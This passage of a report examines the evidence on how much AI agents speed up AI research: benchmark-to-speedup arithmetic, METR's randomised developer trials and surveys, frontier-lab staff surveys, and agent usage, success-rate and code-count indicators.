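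How much these failures slow AI research depends on how much of the work is open-ended. Many projects at a frontier company have a clear target, such as a lower training loss or a cheaper way to serve a model, and an agent can work towards it by trial and error. Agents could speed up progress a great deal if most of it comes from such projects, even without writing a paper that NeurIPS would accept, but strong engineering will help less if progress depends mainly on choosing the right target. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much progress depends on each.

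### Ordinary work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, because much of a research organisation's work is neither a speedrun nor an original paper. It holds the models to the standard it expects of employees. In October 2026, the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 per cent of the requirements. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, although those two had the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index.

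Hong and colleagues warn against reading the October score as 65 per cent of the way to automation, because the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks where they had to infer an unwritten standard from examples. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even when given many examples of Epoch AI's house style. A manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task that scored around 65 per cent.

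Epoch AI has also dropped one task from the test because it became too easy. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, and the staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. At some score between 65 and 100 per cent, a model's output becomes usable without repair. Much of the time saving may come only at that point, so a steady rise in scores could produce a sudden rise in productivity on a given task.

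### Why a benchmark score is not a task speedup

A benchmark score measures how often an agent succeeds or how many requirements it meets. How much the agent speeds up a task also depends on how much of a person's time the agent takes up, which benchmarks mostly leave out.

Benchmark scores don't include the effort of specifying the task. Benchmark developers do this carefully once, but a researcher has to do it for every new job, often before knowing exactly what the result should look like. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, the model solved some software tasks that no earlier public model had solved, but it still occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success. To prevent such mistakes, a researcher has to write longer instructions, which takes up some of the time saved.

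Results also need checking. On a speedrun, this takes almost no effort because a program does it, so an agent can try hundreds of changes and keep the best. Without an automatic check, a person has to read the attempts and choose among them. Published successes leave out some of this work. METR (2026) points out that reports of AI contributions to optimisation problems favour the cases that worked, which makes it hard to generalise from them.

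Failed attempts cost time too. Consider a coding task that takes a researcher four hours by hand. Writing the instructions for an agent takes 20 minutes and checking its work takes 40. If the agent succeeds, the researcher has spent one hour instead of four, a task speedup of 4. If it fails and the researcher has to start again by hand, the total is five hours. The average speedup then depends on the success rate:

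| Success rate | Average time | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 hour | 4.0 |
| 90% | 1.4 hours | 2.9 |
| 50% | 3.0 hours | 1.3 |
| 25% | 4.0 hours | 1.0 |

If its success rate is below 25 per cent, the agent wastes more time than it saves. The break-even rate is the time spent on instructions and checking divided by the time the task takes by hand, so it is higher for short tasks. If a task takes an hour by hand and needs the same instructions and checks, even a perfect agent saves nothing. Success rates also vary widely with the kind of work, as OpenAI has found with the research tasks its staff delegate.

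This calculation underestimates the speedup when a failed attempt produces something useful. If the researcher can repair the agent's code in an hour instead of starting again, a success rate of 50 per cent gives an average of 1.5 hours and a speedup of 2.7, twice the figure in the table. But if the check misses a mistake, the calculation overestimates the speedup. In the learning-rate example, a hidden bug could lead the team to abandon a good idea or use weeks of computing time on a bad one, and the original task would still look like a success.

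Forecasters need to time people at work, because leaderboards don't measure how long instructions, checks and repairs take. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) timed people in a small pilot. Those working with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that others reached in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6.

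## Experiments that time people with and without AI

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can give a misleading estimate of the task speedup, because people choose whether to use AI and those who do may have been faster to begin with. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), social scientists who had adopted coding agents on their own produced more research than those who hadn't, and an automated grader rated their work more highly. This could be because the agents helped or because productive researchers try new tools first. A randomised trial avoids this problem by deciding at random who works with AI. With enough people or tasks, the two groups should be alike in other respects, so a large difference in speed most likely comes from AI.

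### What a trial measures

A trial can randomly assign each person to work with or without AI throughout, or it can randomly assign tasks, so that the same person does some with AI and others without. Randomising tasks gives a more precise estimate from a small group because differences in speed between people don't affect the comparison.

METR's best-known trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), randomised tasks. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project and estimated how long each would take. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The result is the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time with AI forbidden, minus one. A result of −50 per cent means that AI halves the time, a task speedup of 2, and +100 per cent means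 that it doubles the time, a task speedup of 0.5.

The developers had to list their tasks before the coin flip so that each job would be the same with or without AI. A developer with an agent might split one job into three pull requests, or write longer code that does the same thing, and either would raise a count of finished work without any gain in productivity.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked or none. The trial therefore measured the effect of having AI available. Access to AI should never slow down someone who uses it only when it saves time.

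### Trials before 2025

The early trials are out of date because they tested tools far weaker than today's agents. In 2023 Sida Peng and colleagues had developers write a basic web server in JavaScript, some of them with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Those with Copilot took about 56 per cent less time, which made them about 2.3 times as fast. Becker and colleagues object that few real software tasks resemble this one. The developers could see the automatic tests that their program had to pass, and the training data for Copilot's model probably included many similar servers. In 2024 Elise Paradis and colleagues ran a trial at a company, also with an artificial task, and measured a smaller reduction in time, of 21 per cent.

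Cui and colleagues ran an experiment with 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large American company, some of whom received an AI assistant. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), developers with the assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks on average. Weekly pull requests rose by 13 to 22 per cent at Microsoft but by only 8 or 9 per cent at Accenture. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the gains went mainly to junior developers, while senior developers who knew their codebase had little or no measurable gain.

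The 26 per cent increase in the field trials is compatible with Peng's 2.3-fold speedup. If AI makes 37 per cent of a developer's work 2.3 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, total output rises by about 26 per cent. The field trials also counted finished tasks instead of timing a fixed list, so some of the increase may come from developers splitting their work into smaller tasks.

Averages across the literature still depend heavily on studies from this period. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 studies of productivity, ten of them randomised. Half took place in laboratories, and six tested Copilot. Such studies are also hard to combine because they measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 markers of productivity or related outcomes across the research, and a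 typical study used five.

### Slower with AI, but feeling faster

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They worked on mature projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and they had contributed to these projects for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour to complete 246 tasks that took about two hours each. When they were allowed to use AI, most chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

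In METR's experiment, tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The 54 machine-learning experts and 34 economists whom METR offered money for accurate forecasts had not expected a slowdown.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
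| Developers' forecast before each task | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured result | +19% | 0.84 |

The developers' estimate after the study is the most surprising row. They had used the tools for weeks on their own projects, and still overstated the speedup by a factor of about 1.5. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect), so they knew which tasks would be long but misjudged how AI changed those times.

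Screen recordings suggest why the work may have felt faster. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the AI's output. They were also idle slightly more often. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which people can easily mistake for taking less time. However, Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were accepting slower work because it was easier.

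The researchers examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it when it didn't help. They also knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex, and much of what a contributor needed to know about them wasn't written down. Finally, the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they kept.

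These causes affect some kinds of AI research more than others. Like METR's developers, an engineer who maintains a company's training software works with a large codebase and years of unwritten knowledge. The causes matter less for a researcher who writes a new experiment from scratch, and Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large speedups on small new projects. AI tools have become much more reliable since early 2025, so the 19 per cent slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of current tools.

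The trial was also small. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a repeat with the same AI could show anything from a 55 per cent saving in time to a 193 per cent increase, if the effects of AI vary between settings as much as the effects studied in medical and economic trials do. It puts the probability that AI slowed developers on average at 66 to 79 per cent.

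The evidence that developers overestimated how much AI sped them up is stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down. Even at the favourable end of METR's confidence interval, AI increased the time by 2 per cent, while the developers thought it had cut the time by 20 per cent. Correcting for this gap by dividing every self-reported speedup by 1.5 would turn the 1.9 from OpenAI's survey of scientists into about 1.3, but nobody has shown that the same correction applies to other people, later tools or a different survey question. Developers who have used agents for a year may judge the speedup more accurately, or may have forgotten how long the work used to take.

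### When developers refuse to work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and a larger group, made up of 10 developers from the first trial and 47 new ones. They contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, a task speedup of 1.22, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less time, a speedup of 1.04, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both results are therefore consistent with no effect.

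METR (2026) nevertheless believes that AI had begun to speed these developers up and that the trial probably understates the speedup. By then many developers used agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and a growing number declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, so the trial missed the people who expected AI to help them most.

Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did take part told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

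To see how strongly this can bias the result, suppose that a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each by hand, and AI cuts each of them by 10 per cent. The developer also has two tasks that take 20 hours each by hand and two hours each with AI. All ten tasks take 56 hours without AI and 18.4 hours with it, a speedup of 3.0. If the developer withholds the two long tasks from the trial, it measures only 16 hours without AI and 14.4 with it, a speedup of 1.1. The trial then misses most of the benefit, although the developer withheld only a fifth of the tasks. This is a reason to doubt METR's argument that the bias is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing.

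METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away some people who would have accepted working without AI for more money. But it concluded from interviews and surveys that people stayed away mainly because they had higher expectations of AI. Some developers also failed to finish the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

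Agents also complicate the timing, because a developer can do other things while an agent works. Suppose an agent takes an hour on a task, and the developer spends ten minutes of that hour instructing and checking it and the other 50 on something unrelated. The developer could reasonably report either ten minutes or an hour, and the measured speedup would be six times higher with the first figure. Several of METR's developers said this made it hard to report their time.

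A different bias may make trials overstate the speedup. *cyborg evals*, another LessWrong post, argues that engineers who have come to depend on AI are slower without it than engineers were before AI existed. In its hypothetical example, a task that took eight hours in 2024 now takes 20 without AI. If someone does that task in four hours with AI, a trial today would show a speedup of 5, but the speedup over 2024 is only 2. A forecast of how much faster research goes than it used to should use the 2024 baseline. There seems to be no good measurement of how much skill developers have lost.

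METR concluded that its raw data were only very weak evidence for the size of the speedup, and called the method "now unreliable" in its progress report for that winter. It considered several replacements. A shorter, more intensive trial with higher pay might persuade more people to accept random assignment. Randomising people instead of tasks would stop participants from withholding the tasks that AI helps with most, but even more people might refuse to join if they risked losing AI altogether. METR could also give everyone the same task instead of letting developers choose their own.

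A more radical proposal drops the group without AI. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests estimating how long a set of tasks would have taken an engineer in 2022, then timing people on them with the latest tools. A simple JavaScript interpreter, a program that runs other programs, might have taken 80 hours. For 50 such tasks taking about an hour each, the post estimates a cost of around $10,000 per new model, or perhaps ten times as much for experts in a field such as AI research. Any error in the 2022 estimates would carry over to the result. If the interpreter would really have taken 40 hours, the speedup on that task would be half of what the study reported.

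### METR's comparison of two models

METR's fixed-task pilot, published on 30 November 2026, also doesn't require anyone to work without AI. Every participant tried to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which is the further training of an existing model on new data. METR randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model about four months older, and gave everyone eight hours of active human time. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's final performance in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8x speedup.

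This design solves several of the earlier problems. Participants can't withhold tasks because they don't choose them, and few people would turn down a study that gives them a capable model either way. Counting only active human time settles what to record while an agent works alone, but it leaves out the agent's running time and the cost of its computing power, which could matter a lot to a company short of chips.

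The 1.8 measures growth in uplift between two models. It doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI. If people with Opus 4.6 reach the target score 1.5 times as fast as people without AI, people with Fable 5 reach it about 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 gives no speedup, Fable 5 gives a speedup of only 1.8 times. People without AI might also take weeks to reach the same score, which would make the speedup over no AI very large, or never reach it, which would leave the speedup without a meaningful value.

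A pilot on a single task is too little evidence to project a 1.8-fold gain every four months, which would compound to almost sixfold in a year. The task also suits AI unusually well because a program can score every change, as in the speedrun benchmarks. Research without such a clear score may gain much less from a better model.

The measure can also make a modest advantage look large. People usually find the biggest improvements first and make slower progress later. If the Opus 4.6 group had achieved nearly all of its final gain after five hours, an only slightly better model could have matched the eight-hour result in five. To see whether this happened, a forecaster would need to see how performance changed over the whole period. METR published the pilot as a research note, which it reviews less thoroughly than its main research.

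In ordinary software work, a better model may make little visible difference. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used a ban on Fable 5 as a natural experiment. A US export control directive blocked access to the model for 19 days from 12 June 2026, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8. Hua followed 297 of them through their public pull requests and compared them with 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5. The share of the users' pull requests accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available. The confidence interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3 points, so the true effect could easily be zero.

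This is weaker evidence against a speedup than it looks, because the merge rate had almost no room to rise. Before Fable 5 came out, these developers already got 93 per cent of their pull requests merged within a week. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, the developer who wrote the code had also merged it in 95 per cent of cases, usually without approval from anyone else, so a merge rarely shows that another person judged the work to be good. Opus 4.8 is also newer than the Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot, so the users probably lost less when they switched.

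The amount of work is a better test, and it didn't change much either. The developers opened about five pull requests a day before, during and after the ban. Hua also found that when Anthropic released upgrades within its Opus and Sonnet families, developers who switched to the new model got 2.4 per cent more pull requests merged in the following week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9 to +10.2 per cent. A large immediate jump in the number of finished changes is therefore unlikely. But developers with a better model might attempt harder changes instead of more of them, which a count of pull requests wouldn't show.

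### Choice of work and effects over months

Even a perfect trial of fixed tasks would miss some of the ways AI changes research. Several of METR's developers said they now chose different kinds of tasks because agents were good at them. Others did the same task differently when they had AI, for example by writing more tests or documentation. In a trial that records only time, that extra work makes AI look less helpful, even if it saves a colleague hours later.

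People may also need months to learn how to use AI well. In METR's first trial, developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. That is some evidence against fast learning, but it covers only a few weeks with an early tool. An eight-hour session is too short for a researcher who runs several agents overnight to learn what to delegate and how to check the results, or to reorganise a project around the agents if needed.

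A list of tasks fixed in advance also can't include a project that a researcher thinks of only because an agent can do most of it. To count such projects, a trial has to randomise people and follow them long enough to see what they start. Anthropic ran such a trial in 2026 with social scientists who work with data and hadn't yet adopted coding agents. It gave 400 of them two months of free access to Claude Code and surveyed them and a control group over six months.

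Participants offered Claude Code started 14 per cent more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. The trial measured the effect of offering a tool, because the control group was free to use AI too. The two groups' use of AI differed less than one might expect. Among those offered Claude Code, 34 per cent used AI to clean data and 39 per cent used it to check whether results held up under other assumptions, compared with 25 and 28 per cent of the control group. A comparison between heavy users and people with no AI might show a larger effect.

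The extra projects may not have led to papers yet because a social science project often takes more than six months to become a paper. They could also be low-value Cadillac tasks, or good projects waiting for something that Claude Code doesn't speed up, such as a co-author's comments or a decision about what the results mean. Following the same people for another year or two would help distinguish these explanations, because worthwhile projects should eventually lead to papers.

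## What surveys, code counts and usage records from AI labs show

Trials are slow, and most study people outside the frontier companies. The companies can ask their own staff how much AI helps, add up the hours their agents run and log every change to their code. These records cover the people whose productivity matters most for AI progress, and some are only weeks old when the companies publish them. But hardly any of these people still work without AI, so estimating researcher uplift from any of the figures requires guessing what they would have done without it.

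Outsiders also see only part of the evidence. When METR assessed Anthropic in October 2026, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even with full access, METR thought much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a survey of fewer than 20 of its staff who used Claude Opus 4.5 heavily. Their median estimate of their own productivity gain was 2x. The mean was above 3x, so some of them must have given much higher answers.

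In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Mythos Preview, a stronger model. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI model. The newest figure is informal. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic staff now report an uplift of about 12x from the company's internal models. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic.

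These three figures don't reliably show a growth curve, because the respondents changed each time. The first group were heavy users, who would normally report larger gains than their colleagues, so perceived uplift may have risen faster than the figures indicate. But a median from fewer than 20 people could easily have been 1.5 or 3.

Anthropic expected the true uplift in March to be somewhat below 4x, though it found the overall picture plausible. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that the answer depends on what the respondents meant. They might have meant a serial uplift of 4, covering meetings and thinking as well as coding, or only that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

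An example from METR shows that the second claim can be true even when AI has helped little. An academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the website would have taken 120 hours and everything else 36, for a total of 156 hours, or 3.9 times as long. The academic could truthfully report a gain of nearly 4x even if the website hardly mattered and AI didn't help with any other work that week.

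Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude the website. But the question doesn't exclude a dashboard or an extra round of tests that someone added to such a project because AI made it easy.

Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the serial uplift was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. If respondents overestimated as much as developers did in METR's first trial, their 4x would fall only to about 2.7x. It would fall to 1.55x only if most respondents also meant something weaker than serial uplift. Greenblatt expected AI to automate coding in about four years, but would have shortened this to 1.3 years on learning that the 4x was a true serial uplift.

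In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate the job of an entry-level researcher, based mainly on another staff survey, with 16 respondents. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises the survey's sample size and answer options. The key question was whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "below 50 per cent", so someone who thought this was impossible had to give the same answer as someone who put the chance at 45 per cent.

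The survey's framing may also have influenced the answers. In the introduction, Anthropic told staff that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Five people initially gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic then contacted them individually and reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based its view on outside evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

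These flaws would tend to make a model look weaker than it is, whereas the problems with self-reported uplift probably make it look stronger. Forecasters therefore can't apply the same discount to everything a company's staff report about AI.

METR and Greenblatt also recommend different remedies. METR wants larger samples and more neutral wording, while Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who understand exactly what each definition of uplift means, even if they are not typical of the company. Greenblatt's approach seems better for estimating researcher uplift, because if 130 people misread a question in the same way, their median will be wrong however precise it is.

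### Asking about value and speed separately

METR tried to avoid that misreading in its own survey, which it ran between February and April 2026. The 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported a speed gain of 3x. The median gain they reported in the value of their work was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on how METR asked the question.

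METR asked respondents three questions about how AI affected the value of their work: how long they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would still have produced without AI. Answers to the first and last should match, since someone who needs two months without AI to match one month's work produces half as much value per month. But the answers differed noticeably. METR also expected higher answers to the question about copies, because several people lose time coordinating with each other, but found no clear sign that those answers were higher. Most respondents seem to have given rough impressions rather than calculated their answers.

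METR also asked respondents about past and future gains in value from AI. They put the gain at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027. The multiplier rose 54 per cent in the first year and was expected to rise 25 per cent in the second, so the typical respondent expected AI to keep helping more, but at a slowing rate. The 2025 figure is a reason for caution about the others, because it is close to the speedup that developers in METR's first trial believed they were getting at about that time, when METR's measurements showed that AI was slowing them down.

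METR recruited respondents through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's contacts, and only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied. Those who replied may have unusually strong views about AI. METR's own employees reported the smallest value gains of any group. METR suspects that they had heard about the gap between perceived and measured speedup and adjusted their answers, but their work may also differ from that of other respondents.

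METR examined the seven respondents who reported gains of at least 10x on two or more value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

As a further check, METR asked people what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29 per cent of salary. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because most of the benefit goes to employers. It suggests asking managers in future how much value AI adds to their teams' work and what the company would pay to keep the tools.

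Anthropic's 4x is probably closer in meaning to METR's 3x for speed than to METR's 1.4x to 2x for value. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys are estimating how long their current tasks would have taken without AI. If so, much of the apparent difference between Anthropic's staff and other technical workers comes from the wording, and the rest from better models and more practice. Even perfect answers about individual value would leave out changes in how a company organises research and any work that agents do without a person directing them.

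### How much researchers use agents

OpenAI measures its researchers' use of coding agents by dollar value and running time. Its September report says that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. The programmer Simon Willison describes a chart in which the median stays near zero in February, reaches about $150 in June and climbs steeply from late July. The abrupt rise looks more like the result of a new model or tool than a gradual change of habits.

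By OpenAI's November report, median spending had reached $2,400 a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day.

At list prices, $2,400 a day for a typical researcher comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. If it paid another company that much, the spending would be fairly good evidence that it considered the agents worth the money. Instead, it pays for chips and electricity and gives up other uses of those chips, such as running experiments. Individual researchers don't pay the bill either, so they have little reason to stop an agent that is probably not doing anything useful. The dollar figure also rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model, whether or not that model is more useful to them.

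By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. But running time doesn't measure how much human work the agents save. An agent that watches a training run for 16 hours overnight adds two agent-workdays, though it may only save someone from checking the run a few times. An agent that writes a program in ten minutes adds about a fiftieth of a workday, even if the program would have taken a person all day.

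OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Its figures cover most but not all agent use. The November report correctly lists usage under "Inputs", because a company that uses four times as much AI does not necessarily get four times as much from it.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a snapshot of a related measure, the share of AI research that AI itself performs. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to track this share, along with how well people oversee agents and how companies divide their computing power. Forecasters could easily mistake this share for uplift as well. If AI does 90 per cent of the work, the gain in people's productivity can be far less than tenfold because, as Greenblatt points out, they may still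 spend much of their time learning enough about a problem to tell the AI what to do.

### Success on the tasks that researchers delegate

Success rates are more informative, because a successful task has at least produced something a researcher wanted. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without human help an estimated 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing inference code, which runs finished models for users.

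This improvement changes how much time a researcher saves in the earlier example of a four-hour coding task that needs an hour of instructions and checking. At a success rate of 23 per cent, delegating the task takes slightly longer on average than doing it by hand. At 46 per cent, the task speedup is about 1.3, and at 79 per cent it is about 2.2. Delegating inference code, which has a success rate of 25 per cent, would take about as long as writing it by hand. These figures assume that researchers can't tell in advance which attempts will fail, so the real savings are probably larger.

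But the March and October figures describe different sets of tasks, because researchers change what they delegate as they learn what agents can do. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80 per cent of routine tasks and 20 per cent of hard ones. If researchers give it two routine tasks for every eight hard ones, its success rate is 32 per cent. If they later reverse the mix, the rate rises to 68 per cent without any change in the agent.

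Researchers' choice of tasks can also hide an agent's progress. A better agent might complete 90 per cent of routine tasks and 40 per cent of hard ones. If researchers responded by giving it equal numbers of each, its overall success rate would be 65 per cent, lower than the old agent's 68 per cent.

Changes in the work researchers delegated may have pushed OpenAI's average success rate both up and down. Between January and August, researchers used agents much more for monitoring runs, which had a 79 per cent success rate, and this would raise the average. They also delegated more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower it. Comparing only tasks of similar length partly corrects for these changes, but a two-hour monitoring job is still very different from two hours of writing inference code.

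The change in mix probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If the lowest success rate for any kind of work in October was 25 per cent, no mix of that month's rates could average as low as 23 per cent. Some of the improvement must then have come from the agents, unless researchers had also become better at choosing tasks within each kind of work. A company could settle the question by giving agents a random sample of all its research tasks, including those nobody would normally delegate.

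Success also depends on who judges it and how much help the agent had. OpenAI's September report used an AI system to classify outcomes and left out sessions with uncertain results. In the six months before that report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code succeeded at 76 per cent of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic had Claude judge whether each session succeeded, meaning that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. OpenAI uses different tasks and definitions, so this doesn't show that Anthropic's agents were better than OpenAI's.

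None of these rates covers the work researchers do without AI. METR's analysis of coding-agent transcripts, which used one month of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff, has the same gap. METR estimated how long the tasks would have taken without AI, but warned that the result probably overstated the staff's total uplift because the transcripts left out work done without AI. An AI judge made the time estimates, and METR had only 34 tasks with known times to check it against.

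### Experiments and code

By August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI had reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. The number rose along with the use of Codex, but OpenAI's computing power also grew a great deal over the same period, and researchers with more chips can run more experiments even without help from agents.

Counting experiments also gives a quick test the same weight as a week-long training run. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, and researchers made up about 85 per cent of the drop by allocating more to other models. If researchers move to smaller models in such a week, they may run more experiments but learn less from each.

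OpenAI's less formal observations about technical support may be better evidence that agents remove a real bottleneck. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them to work on other improvements. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. An agent that fixes a broken experiment saves time for both the researcher and the expert who would have helped, but OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of how much.

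Code counts are easy to collect but are a limited measure of research progress. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and Kwa notes that coding is only part of the job.

A better record would capture how much effort the code represents, but effort can overstate the code's value. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic cites them as work that wouldn't otherwise have been done. Presumably nobody thought they were worth four years of an engineer's time, so their value to the company was probably well below that.

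In July 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much work had gone into OpenAI's public Codex repository. For each of 7,524 merged pull requests, it had three AI models estimate how many hours an experienced engineer who knew the code would have needed to make the same change without AI. It took the middle estimate and divided those hours evenly among the days the contributors had worked on the change. It then added up the daily hours for each of 41 core contributors.

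In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2 per cent of these contributor-days held more than 24 hours of estimated work, more than any engineer could do by hand in a day. The share a year earlier was 2.0 per cent, but that figure is unreliable because it represents only two of 101 contributor-days. The share fell to about 1 per cent for the rest of 2025, then rose to 5.1 per cent in early 2026. The latest quarter had 844 contributor-days, so the recent rise is unlikely to be chance. However, Epoch AI's confidence intervals treat each day as independent, and one very productive engineer can account for many of those days.

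The estimated hours are less certain than their trend. The three models ranked the changes by size in largely the same order, but for the typical pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimates were double the true hours, the days with "more than 24 hours" of work would hold more than 12, which a determined engineer could manage. Also, if an engineer spent three days designing a change and recorded all the code on the fourth, the analysis would assign all the hours to the fourth day. Epoch AI had no independent record of working hours to check this against.

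Epoch AI calls its figures an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. Codex is a software product, so even a perfect estimate would apply to only one part of AI research. In the latest quarter, 75% of contributor-days held less than 12 hours of estimated work. Days with much more work are becoming more common, but most days' output is still within or close to what a person could produce by hand.

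### How each indicator can mislead

| Indicator | Likely error if read as researcher uplift | Caveat from the organisation that published it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their output (4x in March 2026) | Too high, if people count work they would have skipped without AI | Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower |
| Speed gain in METR's survey (3x) | Too high, because people take on tasks that AI makes cheap | METR expects speed to overstate value |
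| Value gain in METR's survey (1.4x to 2x) | Probably too high, but by less | People may overestimate how much AI helps them |
| Agent running time at OpenAI (3.1 workdays per human workday) | Usually too high; too low where agents work much faster than people | OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and says they miss some usage |
| Daily AI use per OpenAI researcher ($2,400) | Unclear, because spending measures an input and depends on prices | The same caveats apply |
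| Success on delegated two-to-four-hour tasks (46%) | Either direction, as researchers change what they delegate | Success rates could be more useful than code counts but are hard to validate |
| Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI (a record in August 2026) | Too high, because computing power grew as well | OpenAI notes the growth in computing power |
| Merged code per Anthropic engineer (eightfold) | Too high, because code is only part of research and AI may write more of it than necessary | Anthropic says that it measures quantity over quality |
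| Codex contributor-days with over 24 hours of estimated work (8%) | Too high, because engineers would have built less without AI | Epoch AI calls its estimates an upper bound on time saved |

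## From faster tasks to a more productive researcher

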